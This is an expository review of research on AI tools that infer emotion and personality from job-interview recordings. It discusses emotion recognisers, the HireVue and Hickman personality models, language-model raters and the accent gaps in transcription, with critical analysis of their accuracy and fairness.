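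Progress between mid-2025 and October 2026 looks small on this test, though the clips differ. The audio language models, which answer written questions about a recording, had no special training for the task. Their stated probabilities were also poor, since a program that ignored the recording and always gave the overall frequency of each emotion would have come closer to the listeners' votes than any of the six models. Zhang and colleagues found that performance also depends on the wording of the prompt. For one model, the best and worst of five prompts differed by more than 20 points of macro-F1 on 11 of 35 collections. Neither comparison included the leading commercial models, which may do better.

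When an emotion is rare, most of a recogniser's reports of it can be wrong. In the podcasts that Busso and colleagues didn't filter for emotion, listeners labelled only 116 of 14,822 clips (0.8%) as fear. Suppose a recogniser correctly labels 43% of clips for each emotion and spreads its errors evenly over the other seven labels. In 10,000 such clips, it would correctly flag about 34 of the 78 fearful ones and wrongly flag about 805 others, so only 4% of its "fear" labels would be right. Developers can raise the threshold for reporting fear, but the software will then miss more of the real cases.

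A score that a vendor attributes to the voice may also come largely from the words. When Bellver-Soler and colleagues gave the best audio language model only the transcripts, its macro-F1 was 0.261, 84% of its original 0.311. An employer who buys such a model to get more than sentiment analysis may therefore be getting mostly a better form of sentiment analysis than TextBlob's.

### When the recordings change

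A model usually does best on recordings that resemble its training data. *SpEmoC* (2026) tested a model that uses the face, voice and words together. After training on MELD, the model reached a macro-F1 of 38.6 out of 100 on other MELD clips, but only 17.6 and 21.0 on two other collections. Guessing among the seven emotions would score about 14 or less.

Recognisers that use sound alone show similar weaknesses. *SETEAB* (2026) compared four of them by training each on one collection and testing it on another, using every pairing of four collections that included IEMOCAP and MELD. The best recogniser averaged 37.5% accuracy. In *HyPASE* (2026), WavLM trained on MELD was right 34% to 49% of the time on three other collections.

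Larger models may lose less. In the same comparison, an audio language model fully retrained on MELD scored 60% to 83% on those three collections. The 83% was on IEMOCAP, which researchers often cut down to four emotions, so random guessing would score higher there. Some audio language models were also trained on the recordings used to test them. Zhang and colleagues note that one model's training data include both IEMOCAP and MELD, and that the developers of another haven't disclosed theirs.

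*Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) cites an estimate that 80.77% of papers using the IEMOCAP dataset report results that others can't reproduce, mainly because the dataset has no standard split into training and test clips. If a vendor quotes a high accuracy on IEMOCAP, a buyer should ask which clips and emotions the test included.

### What listeners hear and what speakers feel

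Like most accuracy figures for sentiment tools, the results on MELD and MSP-Podcast measure agreement with other people's impressions, and the MSP-Podcast labels don't include the speakers' own reports of how they felt.

In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) measured the gap between speakers' ratings of their own emotions and other people's ratings of them. They used MuSE, a collection of unscripted monologues that last two minutes on average, about as long as an interview answer. The speakers, 28 college students according to *More Similar than Dissimilar* (2025), rated their own valence and arousal just after each monologue, and other people later rated the recordings.

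The researchers compared the ratings using the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC). It resembles an ordinary correlation but also falls when two sets of ratings differ in their average or spread:

CCC = 2 × r × σₓ × σᵧ / [σₓ² + σᵧ² + (x̄ − ȳ)²]

If listeners always rated a speaker's feelings exactly one standard deviation too high, r would be 1 and the CCC would be 2/3.

| Comparison on MuSE | Arousal | Valence |
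|---|---|---|
| Listeners and speakers | −0.18 | 0.35 |
| WavLM and listeners | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| WavLM and speakers | 0.03 | 0.26 |

WavLM, trained on podcasts, predicted fairly well how aroused the students sounded to listeners, but its predictions had almost no relation to how aroused the students said they felt. The software can't account for most of this drop in accuracy, because the human listeners did no better. Valence was easier to predict, but a CCC of 0.26 is still weak.

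People's reports of their own feelings are imperfect too. A student might misjudge how tense she was, or use the scale differently from her classmates. A single rating for two minutes of speech also hides any changes during that time. So even with a near-zero result, voices may carry some trace of felt arousal that a single rating misses.

El-Tawil and colleagues did find one condition that favoured prediction, which was that the monologue was personally significant to the speaker. A language model rated this significance, and performance in predicting speakers' valence reached 0.8 for the most significant monologues but was close to zero for the least significant. However, the 0.8 came from the same language model that had rated the significance, and it had only the transcripts. Models that used words consistently beat WavLM in this comparison. A candidate telling a story she cares deeply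 about may therefore reveal whether her feelings about it are good or bad, but mainly through what she says.

### Interview nerves and lasting traits

Suppose the software does detect real tension in a candidate's voice. The tension is still a state, which may have begun when the camera came on and may end with the interview. Emotional stability, the Big Five trait that seems closest to it, is lasting. In simple terms:

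tension in the recording = the person's usual level + the effect of this interview + measurement error

Software can't separate a speaker's lasting traits from their temporary state using a single recording. MuSE, for example, contains recordings of the same students in both stressed and unstressed conditions. Someone who had only the stressed recording of a student might take them for an anxious person, though their lasting traits were the same in both sessions.

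The lack of a baseline affects even basic measurements such as pitch. A man's voice might rise from its normal pitch of 110 Hz to 125 Hz when he is nervous, and still be much lower than a relaxed woman's at 200 Hz. Software can adjust for the usual difference between men and women, but without a baseline it can't adjust for this man's normal pitch.

Agrawal and colleagues trained classifiers to predict "calmness" and "not stressed" in the mock interviews from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Their best accuracies were 79% and 82%, using the face, voice and words. Judging by these percentages, the test set probably had only 28 videos, in which case a single video would change the accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. The labels were averages of online workers' ratings of each recording, so they describe how calm a student looked and sounded in one practice interview. That could be useful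 feedback for the student, but it doesn't show how calm the same person would be at work.

Nerves in an interview could be a fair sample of nerves at work for some jobs, such as television reporting, where a person has to sound composed in front of a camera. An employer filling such a job can justify measuring how nervous a candidate sounds because the task requires composure, without calling nervousness a trait. In most jobs, people have time to get used to their colleagues, so their nerves in the interview may not carry over to work.

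### The dispute over vocal expression

Psychologists disagree about how reliably a voice expresses emotion. According to the basic-emotion view, associated with Paul Ekman, a few emotions such as anger and fear each have a characteristic expression that people in very different cultures can recognise. Critics such as Lisa Feldman Barrett argue that the way people express an emotion varies with the person and the situation, and that one expression can accompany several emotions.

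Some of the best recent evidence for shared vocal signals comes from Bellver-Soler and colleagues, who trained a model only on English and Italian speech and tested it on 21 new collections in 13 languages. In 17 of them, the words gave no clue to the emotion, often because actors had spoken the same sentences in different moods. The model reached an average macro-F1 of 0.419 on those 17, while chance over all 21 was 0.172. It couldn't have done so if the sound of anger were arbitrary or entirely local. El-Tawil and colleagues also found that sound predicted listeners' ratings of arousal in podcasts about twice as well as words did (a CCC of 0.65 compared with 0.32).

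The critics can answer that most of those 17 collections are acted. Actors who want an audience to recognise anger will use its conventional signs, which may be widespread without being how angry people usually talk. Listeners agree less about the emotion in natural speech, and least when nobody has picked out the emotional clips. Busso and colleagues also point out that the single label "anger" covers both hot and cold anger, which differ greatly in arousal.

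In IEMOCAP, the actors' ratings of their own feelings agreed much better with the listeners' ratings (a CCC of 0.56 for arousal and 0.78 for valence) than the students' did in MuSE. This may help the defenders less than it seems to, because the actors gave their ratings after watching the recordings. They may have judged their performances much as any viewer would, and El-Tawil and colleagues think this timing probably explains the difference.

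Supporters and critics of the basic-emotion view could both accept that voices carry some information about emotion, enough to beat chance over thousands of clips. The basic-emotion view leaves more room for better software to improve on that. If the critics are right, some of the missing information isn't in the recording, so better software can't recover it. The MuSE results favour the critics on felt arousal, but they come from one small group of students. Even if the basic-emotion view is right, a candidate has good reason to control her voice, and a recogniser would then measure how well she controls it.

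### An interview system that combines voice and words

Kamakaev and Mahbub (2026), in *Artificially Intelligent Interviewer*, an article published in April, describe a system that puts many of these methods together. A recruiter uploads a recording and, if available, a transcript. VADER scores the words, with help from a language model called RoBERTa. A classifier trained on IEMOCAP and MELD uses MFCCs, pitch and energy to label the voice happy, sad, angry or neutral. The recruiter then receives a report with a final score:

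final score = 50% sentiment + 30% personality + 10% emotion + 10% audio quality

To score personality, the software multiplies the sentiment score, s, by a fixed number for each trait. It uses no questionnaire or personality ratings. The score for neuroticism, the opposite of emotional stability, is 1 − 0.8s. The table uses a range of −1 to +1 for s, the same as VADER's score.

| Trait | Formula | s = −0.5 | s = 0 | s = 0.5 |
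|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 1.00 × s | −0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.10 × s | −0.55 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Extraversion | 1.05 × s | −0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Agreeableness | 1.20 × s | −0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Neuroticism | 1 − 0.80 × s | 1.40 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The five trait scores are therefore all derived from one number. Every pair has a correlation of exactly +1 or −1, so the system can't describe someone as conscientious but reserved, or as anxious but kind. Personality also adds no information to the final score, and sentiment makes up 80% of the weight. Personality models trained on human ratings at least allow the traits to differ.

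The neuroticism score also affects the sentiment score it is derived from. Kamakaev and Mahbub treat a value above 0.7 as high, and on the assumed scale every answer with s below 0.375 exceeds that threshold, including all neutral answers and many that VADER would classify as positive. (If the software first rescales s to run from 0 to 1, a neutral answer gets 0.6, which is below the threshold.) When neuroticism is high and the voice shows signs of stress, the system may move a borderline neutral answer towards negative. A candidate who gives a neutral answer in a nervous voice could therefore lose points for nerves under a rule that treats them as part of her personality. The article's conclusion, however, says the neuroticism adjustment protects emotionally expressive candidates.

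Kamakaev and Mahbub chose the weights by judgement and didn't fit them to any hiring outcome. They gave sentiment the most weight because they consider it the most direct sign of how candidates form their answers, and they describe the result as a practical compromise between clarity, computing requirements and coverage. The studies they cite concern the speaking styles of chief executives, recruiters' preferences among personality traits, and the detection of personality and emotion in text. The article doesn't explain how these studies lead to weights of 50, 30, 10 and 10. The researchers say that the weights aren't universally optimal and that employers can change them. An employer that changes them will also be guessing unless it has data on how its own hires turned out.

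The weight given to audio quality is also odd. The researchers say that audio quality reflects the recording as well as the voice, so a candidate could lose points for having a cheap microphone.

Kamakaev and Mahbub tested one component properly, the one that labels sentiment as positive, neutral or negative. On lines from MELD that it hadn't trained on, its accuracy was 64% and its kappa 0.40, compared with 44% and 0.16 for a simpler combination of VADER and one acoustic measurement. This is a real improvement, but judging by the published counts, about half the lines were neutral, so always answering "neutral" would have been more accurate than the simpler system. The new system correctly labelled 78% of the neutral lines but only 49% of the negative ones, slightly fewer than the simpler system did. They attribute the missed negative lines partly to the restrained language of interviews,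 but the MELD lines come from a sitcom.

Kamakaev and Mahbub report no accuracy figure for the emotion classifier and no test on recordings of real candidates. Since the classifier was trained on actors' speech, the drops in accuracy in other studies suggest it would do worse in interviews. For personality, they checked that positive sentiment went with extraversion and agreeableness and negative sentiment with neuroticism, but the formulas guarantee that result for any recording. They call the final score their main indicator of success, but they don't compare it with an interviewer's judgement, a personality questionnaire or anyone's performance at work.

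## Inferring personality from interview answers with trained models

Kamakaev and Mahbub's formulas turn one sentiment score into five trait scores without using personality ratings. A trained model learns from people whose personalities have been rated, and researchers can test how well it works on people who weren't in the training data.

### Building and testing a model

Hickman and colleagues started with 1,073 usable mock interviews from three groups. The first group, 324 online workers, talked about a personal subject, or about their dream job and a setback. The second, 432 students, introduced themselves and described a time they led others and a time they worked well in a team. The third, 317 students, answered five questions, each meant to bring out one of the Big Five traits. For example, the question for conscientiousness was about managing a long project.

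Most participants rated themselves on a personality questionnaire, and at least three trained students watched each recording and rated the speaker on the same five traits. The study calls these students interviewers, but they only watched the participants on video.

Next, software measured the words, voice and face, and a statistical method turned the measurements into a prediction for each trait:

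predicted trait = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Each x is a feature, such as the word count, and each b is its weight. With so many features and only a few hundred people, some features will match the ratings by chance. Perhaps three of the most outgoing people happened to mention dogs. Hickman and colleagues used elastic net regression, which limits this problem by choosing the weights that make the following sum as small as possible:

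Σ(rating − prediction)² + λ × [α × Σ|b| + (1 − α) × Σb²]

The first part grows with the prediction errors and the second with the size of the weights, so a feature has to reduce the errors enough to offset the penalty on its weight. The setting λ controls how strongly the method penalizes large weights, and α controls whether it mostly drops weak features or keeps them with small weights.

To test the models on new people, the researchers divided each group into ten parts. They trained the models on nine parts, predicted the ratings in the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. In a harder test, they used the models from one group to score the other two, who had answered different questions. Employers need this second kind of evidence because some vendors let them write their own questions. Another 99 students took the same interview twice, an average of 16 days apart.

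### A reputation or a self-description

Questionnaires measure how people see themselves, and observers' ratings measure the impression they make on others. Hickman and colleagues, following the psychologist Hogan, call these identity and reputation. Self-ratings and observers' ratings correlated at 0.33 for extraversion but only 0.09 for conscientiousness, so no model could match both closely.

The table shows correlations averaged over the five traits. The first two columns of results compare the models' scores with the kind of rating used to train them. The last column compares the scores from each person's two interviews.

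| Ratings used for training | New people, same questions | New people, new questions | Two interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observers' ratings | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Self-reports | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.46 |

The models trained on observers' ratings lost little accuracy when the questions changed. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.37 with the observers' ratings, so they accounted for about 14% of the variation. The models trained on self-reports accounted for only about 0.5% of the variation in self-reports, so they would be useless for predicting how candidates see themselves.

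Even so, the self-report models were nearly as repeatable as the others. Their scores for emotional stability had a retest correlation of 0.76, but correlated at only 0.10 with people's self-ratings when the questions were new. These models were measuring something fairly stable about how people answered, but not the trait as people reported it.

The observers' ratings had an advantage over self-ratings as a training target because the observers and the software worked from the same recording. People who rate themselves can draw on years of thoughts and feelings that never appear on camera. Someone who lies awake worrying may give a relaxed three-minute answer, in which case neither an observer nor a model is likely to detect the worry.

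Better agreement with observers therefore doesn't prove that the observers judged people correctly. Hickman and colleagues acknowledge that observers may share stereotypes, for example about physical appearance. A model could learn such a stereotype and still pass a test on new people, because other observers would hold it too.

The researchers looked for independent evidence in the students' school records. Scores for conscientiousness correlated at 0.09 to 0.22 with results on the ACT, an American college admission test, and scores for extraversion correlated at 0.12 to 0.22 with high-school grades. These correlations are weak, but they show that the scores reflect more than shared impressions. None of the five trait scores correlated reliably with college grades.

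### Differences between traits

The results vary widely by trait, which the averages don't show. The next table covers only the models trained on observers' ratings. Its second column of results uses new people who answered the same questions. For the last column, the researchers scored a student's first interview with a model from one group and the second with a model from another.

| Trait | Self-ratings and observers | Model and observers | Same model, two interviews | Different models, two interviews |
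|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Openness | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Agreeableness | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| Emotional stability | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.05 |

The models did best on extraversion, which is easy to observe. By the study's measure, they matched the observers' average at least as well as a single observer would. For emotional stability, two models with the same label gave the same people almost unrelated scores. An employer who changed vendors could therefore reject different candidates as too anxious, even if both vendors could show some agreement with human raters.

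Many of the features with consistent weights make sense. In all three groups, people got higher extraversion scores if they talked more, louder and faster, and if their smiles varied more. Phrases containing "help" raised agreeableness scores, and long words raised conscientiousness scores.

But some of the same features would be easy to exploit. A higher word count raised the scores for extraversion and conscientiousness in every group, so a candidate could probably improve both by talking longer. The word "love" raised the score for agreeableness. In two of the three groups, words for anxiety and other negative emotions lowered the score for emotional stability. A trained model can therefore make the same mistake as the word lists and mark a candidate down for saying she was afraid when the question was about a difficult situation.

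### Using a model in a new setting

A model can fail if the text it scores differs too much from the text it was trained on. In *Validity Evidence for Off-the-Shelf Language-Based Personality Assessment Using Video Interviews*, Hickman, Tay and Woo (2019) tested IBM's Watson Personality Insights, a commercial tool trained on tweets and their writers' self-reports. IBM reported that the tool's scores for Twitter users had an average correlation of 0.33 with self-reports. The researchers ran the tool on transcripts of 166 short video interviews and compared its scores with self-reports and with the ratings of three doctoral students.

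| Trait | IBM and self-reports | IBM and observers |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Openness | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Agreeableness | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Neuroticism | −0.20 | −0.41 |

The tool's neuroticism scores ran opposite to observers' ratings, so an employer who used them to avoid anxious candidates would have tended to choose the people observers found most anxious. The tool also tended to give higher neuroticism scores to people it rated as more conscientious (a correlation of 0.70), although the two traits are normally negatively correlated. A buyer could not have learned this from IBM's figure for tweets alone.

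Moving from practice interviews to real ones seems to cause fewer problems, though the evidence is limited. Stevenor and colleagues trained text-based models on observers' ratings of low-stakes interviews and used them to score 107 real applicants. The scores were closer to interviewers' ratings than to ratings by the applicants themselves or their references, so the models were still measuring reputation, specifically the one people acquire in an interview.

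The models distinguished poorly between the traits, as did the interviewers, the applicants and the references. The models' scores for every trait except emotional stability also correlated strongly with the number of words spoken. These models used a language model's numerical summary of each answer, which is supposed to reflect meaning, so better language processing had not removed the advantage of talking at length.

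Stevenor and colleagues could compare the scores with supervisors' later ratings of job performance for only 25 people. The correlations were weak to moderate and could have been due to chance, since a correlation in a sample of that size has to reach about 0.40 to be distinguishable from zero. An 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.24 would have required about 134 people.

### HireVue's competency scores

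HireVue had access to far more applicants. *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* (Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, 2024) tested the company's models for 15 competencies, including adaptability, problem solving and dependability. Four of the five authors work for HireVue, so the company was largely testing its own product. Still, the study used data from real applicants and their later performance at work, which academic researchers have struggled to get.

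The software learned from scores that 30 trained raters gave to answers from applicants for a wide range of jobs, and it used only the transcripts.

| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Software and raters, same competency | 0.66 |
| Software's scores for different competencies | 0.58 |
| Same applicant, about six weeks apart | 0.72 |
| Software's score and job performance | 0.24 |

The convergent correlation of 0.66 is high considering that the raters didn't fully agree with one another. Their average marks also had a reliability of 0.66, which would limit even a perfect model to a correlation of about 0.81. The retest figure is well above the 0.50 for the personality models, even though the interviews were further apart.

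The 0.58 is the discriminant figure, which should be much lower than the convergent one if the software measures 15 different things. A gap of only 0.08 implies that the scores mostly reflect one general quality, such as how good the answer sounds overall. Someone who scores high on dependability will usually score high on problem solving too.

This matters most to a recruiter who wants to know a candidate's particular strengths and weaknesses. Suppose a candidate scores higher on problem solving than on dependability. A standard formula estimates how reliable the difference between two such scores is:

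reliability of the difference = (reliability − correlation) / (1 − correlation) = (0.72 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.33

Although each score is fairly reliable, the difference between them is mostly noise. The formula assumes that the errors in the two scores are unrelated, and the two figures come from different applicants, so 0.33 is only a rough estimate. Even so, a recruiter would be safer using the overall result than relying heavily on the profile.

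Some of the overlap is probably real, since people who solve problems well may also be more dependable, but some probably comes from how HireVue built the models. Its engineers adjusted a language model to predict the raters' marks for communication, then used the numbers it produced as inputs for scoring all 15 competencies. The software's communication scores had an average correlation of 0.74 with its scores for the other competencies, higher than their correlation with the raters' marks for communication. Liff and colleagues add that a candidate who explains things badly gives raters less evidence of other skills.

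In HireVue's defence, this is a strict test, because two scores from the same software share its errors. Hickman and colleagues' personality models had a similar gap, with average correlations of 0.37 for the same trait and about 0.30 for different traits. Human interviewers did worse in an earlier study that Hickman and colleagues use for comparison, where two measures of the same trait correlated at 0.32, while different traits measured by the same method correlated at about 0.43.

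Correlations with job performance ranged from 0.20 to 0.27 across five groups of workers, 1,124 people in all. The performance measures varied, and included a customer survey for call-centre staff at a healthcare company and a supervisor's rating of maintenance workers on a single three-point question. Liff and colleagues didn't adjust the average correlation of 0.24 for errors in these measures or for the absence of candidates who were never hired, either of which could mean the true link is stronger.

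Even so, a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in performance. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, the higher-scoring of two candidates would be the better worker 58% of the time.

Liff and colleagues also compared demographic groups. The largest disadvantage for any group was 0.14 standard deviations in the training sample and 0.20 in the samples with performance data. HireVue had penalised group differences while training the models, which slightly reduced their accuracy. For the training sample, software estimated each applicant's sex, race and age group from a still image, because employers hadn't supplied the information.

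### From faces and voices to words

HireVue dropped facial analysis in 2020 and also left the pitch, tone and rhythm of speech out of the models in the 2024 study. Liff and colleagues explain that earlier research had found larger group differences in models that used nonverbal behaviour, that some facial software works less well on darker skin, and that applicants may object to a computer judging their gestures. They want substantial evidence that such features improve predictions without harming any group before anyone uses them in hiring again.

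Buyers haven't always been able to tell which features mattered. Hickman and colleagues noted that some vendors claimed to rely mostly on what candidates say but had made conflicting statements about the role of the face and voice.

Leaving out the face and voice probably reduces accuracy only slightly for most traits. In Hickman and colleagues' models, words carried 80–87% of the weight for agreeableness, emotional stability and openness, and 54% for conscientiousness. But for extraversion, the voice carried 38%, words 34% and the face 28%. A company that hires for sociability would therefore probably lose the most accuracy by using a text-only system.

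HireVue's models don't use sentiment analysis either. Liff and colleagues note that it can make an applicant seem negative for telling a story about an unpleasant customer, a problem TextBlob shares. Their models combine individual words with a language model's summary of each word in context, and learn from raters which patterns go with good answers.

### Language models as personality raters

A general-purpose language model can rate an answer without any training on interviews, which researchers call zero-shot rating. A developer describes the trait, supplies the transcript and asks for a score. This makes a personality scorer much cheaper to build, but the scorer is not fitted to human ratings.

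*Can Large Language Models Assess Personality from Asynchronous Video Interviews?* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on simulated interviews with 685 people. The two models predicted personality ratings about as well as a model built for this task, and sometimes better. But their accuracy varied between traits, they showed some biases, and their retest reliability was insufficient. Both models are now old, but later studies have found several of the same problems.

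One reason for the slow progress was a lack of good recordings to train and test on. With *AVI-Personality*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) released 3,876 videos of 646 people applying for a fictitious management traineeship. Participants answered two general questions and four designed to bring out particular traits. For agreeableness, for example, they described how they react when someone annoys them. At least three raters with nine hours of training assessed each participant, who also completed a questionnaire.

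The traits come from HEXACO, a model similar to the Big Five that adds honesty-humility. Self-ratings and observers' ratings correlated at 0.42 for extraversion and 0.41 for conscientiousness on the targeted questions, but at only 0.22 for honesty-humility. So even with better questions and training, observers' ratings only partly matched self-ratings.

Professional recruiters also rated the participants on four competencies and on overall interview performance. All five ratings reflected a single underlying factor. The small gap in HireVue's figures may therefore come as much from the way people judge interviews as from the software.

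Zhang and colleagues compared many AI systems on 130 people they had kept out of the training data. They measured accuracy by the mean squared error, where lower is better:

mean squared error = Σ(prediction − rating)² / n

| System | Information used | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| HFUT-VisionXL, best overall | Words, voice and face | 0.123 |
| PersonalityLLM, trained on interviews | Words | 0.125 |
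| Swin Transformer | Face and movement | 0.161 |
| Whisper | Voice recording | 0.190 |
| GPT-4, zero-shot | Words | 0.638 |

The best text-only system was almost as accurate as the best system that also used the voice and face, which supports HireVue's decision to rely on words. GPT-4's large error could come largely from rating people too high. A model that rated everyone exactly 0.8 points too high on the five-point scale would have a mean squared error of 0.64, even if it ranked everyone perfectly.

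A low error can also mislead, because most people's ratings are close to the average and a system can keep its error low by giving everyone a middling score. *EMMR* (Hu, Zong and colleagues, 2026) reports the same errors for Swin Transformer on these interviews, but the model's correlations with the observers' ratings average 0.02. An employer who wants to rank candidates needs the correlation, and should ask for it if a vendor supplies only an error figure.

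### Inferring emotion first and personality from it

Hu and colleagues' system, EMMR, works in two stages. In the first, one AI model describes the emotions it infers from the face, for example "enthusiastic" with a note about smiling and widened eyes. Another describes the emotions it infers from the voice, and a third removes repeated and vague descriptions. In the second stage, a language model uses the remaining descriptions and the transcript to rate each trait from 1 to 5.

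Hu and colleagues tested EMMR on the AVI-Personality interviews and on an older set of 685. The table shows average correlations with the observers' ratings.

| System | Older interviews | AVI-Personality |
|---|---|---|
| EMMR | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Kimi-Audio, sound recording only | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5, transcript only | 0.66 | 0.28 |

The older interviews had four questions per trait, while AVI-Personality had only one, which probably explains much of the difference between the columns. An employer who wants a usable trait score may gain more from asking more questions than from adding another AI model.

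EMMR's lead on AVI-Personality comes almost entirely from extraversion. On the other three traits, its average correlation was 0.47, compared with 0.45 for Kimi-Audio. On extraversion, EMMR reached 0.35, while the other five language models all had slightly negative correlations. This is odd because extraversion is usually the easiest trait to judge, and it makes the overall improvement look less dependable.

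The transcript still mattered most to EMMR's accuracy. Removing it raised the error on the older interviews from 0.171 to 0.478, while removing the emotion descriptions raised the error to 0.250.

Even where the descriptions helped, the software may not have identified the candidates' emotions correctly. The descriptions mention smiles and eye contact, which the observers could also see, so they could bring the predictions closer to the observers' judgements even if the emotion labels were wrong. Labels from emotion recognition software often differ from what speakers say they feel, and a candidate may smile out of politeness. A system like EMMR is therefore better described as predicting first impressions than as inferring personality from emotions.

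### Showing the model rated examples

If language models score candidates higher or lower than human raters do, showing them how people scored similar answers may help. Shan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Cross-Protocol Personality Assessment with LLMs*, using examples from a different set of interview questions. Their system rewrites the old answers to fit the new questions, finds the 50 people most similar to the candidate and selects five of them with varied personality ratings. Three language models use these examples to rate the candidate, and the system averages their scores.

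On AVI-Personality, the examples reduced the mean squared error from 0.405 to 0.228. GPT-5 without examples had an error of 0.646. When Shan and colleagues instead used AVI-Personality to help score the older interviews, the error fell less, from 0.199 to 0.165. Copying the average rating of the five similar people worked worse than having the language models interpret the examples.

This is a practical advance for employers who write new questions and have no ratings for them. But its error of 0.228 is still higher than the 0.161 of Swin Transformer, which was trained on ratings from the same interviews. Even an error of 0.161 can be reached with almost no ability to rank people. The three language models also agreed only weakly on some traits, with single-rater reliability as low as 0.27, so a candidate's score could depend noticeably on which model the developer chose.

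Zero-shot ratings can even correlate negatively with human ratings. In *E-AVI*, Wang, Che and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on RecruitView, a public collection of answers with ratings for personality and interview performance. The model's scores had a rank correlation of −0.42 with the human ratings, so it tended to give higher scores to candidates whom people rated lower. On interviews with hotel employees, its correlation was +0.33. The test sets were small, with about 30 people in RecruitView and fewer in the hotel data, but a buyer can't assume that a result from one set of interviews will hold for another.

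Wang and colleagues' own system, trained on human ratings, reached 0.54 on RecruitView and 0.64 on the hotel interviews. It also lists its evidence as timestamped observations from the recording. Two people checked 870 of these observations against the videos and found 80.8% fully supported, 12.1% partly supported or overstated, and 7.1% unsupported.

A recruiter could use such a list to find and check the relevant part of an answer. But the list doesn't fully explain the score, because the system also uses numerical summaries of the recording that people can't interpret. The rank correlation on RecruitView fell from 0.54 to 0.44 without the listed evidence, and to 0.26 without the numerical summaries.

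The newest OpenAI model in these comparisons was GPT-5, which later models have overtaken. Better models will probably follow instructions more consistently and misunderstand candidates less often, but they will still have only the interview as evidence.

### Compared with interviewers and questionnaires

In an ordinary structured interview, a person asks every candidate the same questions and rates the answers on a fixed scale. Liff and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 105 results in which these ratings had an average correlation of 0.32 with job performance, compared with 0.24 for HireVue's software. Under the bell-curve assumption, the better-rated of two candidates would be the better worker 60% of the time with human interviewers and 58% with the software.

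That is a small loss for a company with a huge number of applicants. Liff and colleagues estimate that software would save 12,500 hours a year for an employer that screens 25,000 people and spends half an hour on each. But they had no human ratings of the workers whose performance they tracked, so their comparison of software with interviewers is between different people in different jobs. An employer could compare the two more fairly by having both score the same candidates and checking the scores against performance a year later.

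Questionnaires are the more natural alternative to trained models for scoring personality. They are cheap, their results are more stable over time, and they measure self-description directly, which the models trained on self-reports failed to do. Their main weakness is that candidates can exaggerate. Scores from trained models may be harder to fake, but Hickman and colleagues say that nobody yet knows, and a candidate who has heard that long answers score well could simply give longer ones.

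According to Hickman, Tay and Woo, personality ratings from co-workers, family and friends, who know the person well, have about twice the validity of self-reports. Interview models, however, learn from the ratings of strangers who have watched a few minutes of video. In AVI-Personality, observers' ratings accounted for 18–27% of the variation in recruiters' marks, while self-reports accounted for only 3–11%. But the recruiters had watched the same videos as the observers, so the two groups may have formed the same impressions.

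Hickman and colleagues suggest using interview models for visible traits such as extraversion and questionnaires for traits that are harder to observe. A questionnaire would then measure emotional stability, even though this might seem to be the trait that a system looking for signs of emotion could measure best.

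## Which candidates are mis-scored and how that changes who is hired

Software that is accurate on average can still be much less accurate for some groups of candidates than for others. It may transcribe one accent almost perfectly and another badly, or lower a score because the candidate mentions a disability. Such errors can arise when the software transcribes an answer, scores the words, or measures the voice or face. They matter most if an employer rejects everyone below a fixed score.

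### Transcription errors by accent and dialect

Speech-recognition software still makes more errors for some speakers than for others. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine systems on about 43,000 short recordings. The table shows word error rates for two of them, OpenAI's largest Whisper model and Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, which is newer and built around a language model.

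| Speakers | Whisper | Qwen3-ASR |
|---|---|---|
| White Americans | 9.4% | 2.8% |
| Black Americans | 10.2% | 8.5% |
| American accent | 7.5% | 5.8% |
| African accent | 13.0% | 8.0% |
| Indian accent | 19.0% | 7.8% |

The figures for Black and White Americans come from recordings of the same prompted sentences, so vocabulary can't explain the gap. Black speakers had the highest error rate in all nine systems, although Whisper's small gap between Black and White speakers could be due to chance. Qwen3-ASR had a lower average error rate than Whisper but a wider gap, because it made 70% fewer errors for White speakers and only 17% fewer for Black speakers.

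About half of Whisper's errors on Indian accents were words it had added. It turned "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" into "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". A recruiter who read only the transcript would find a fluent sentence and have no reason to doubt it.

Pauses can make transcription errors more common. In one test, inserting silence equal to a quarter of each recording's length led a smaller version of Whisper to make about four times as many errors on African accents but hardly any more on Canadian ones. Candidates often stop to think, so a test on fluent reading may miss this problem.

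Newer transcription software hasn't reliably closed the gaps between accents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, they compared a standard American or southern British accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points across the sets and narrowed clearly over time in only two. Most accents would show smaller gaps, because the researchers chose the worst case in each set. One new system had an error rate 65 percentage points higher than an earlier one for the same accent, so an employer should repeat its checks whenever a vendor changes its transcription software.

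Speech recognition sometimes transcribes non-native speakers more accurately than native speakers. On the prompted sentences, Whisper's error rate was 8.2% for native English speakers and 3.8% for native Mandarin speakers. Ginjala and colleagues attribute the gap to the large share of Black and Native American speakers in the native English group. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) also reports better-than-average results for several non-native groups in this collection, but cautions that some groups had too few speakers to judge.

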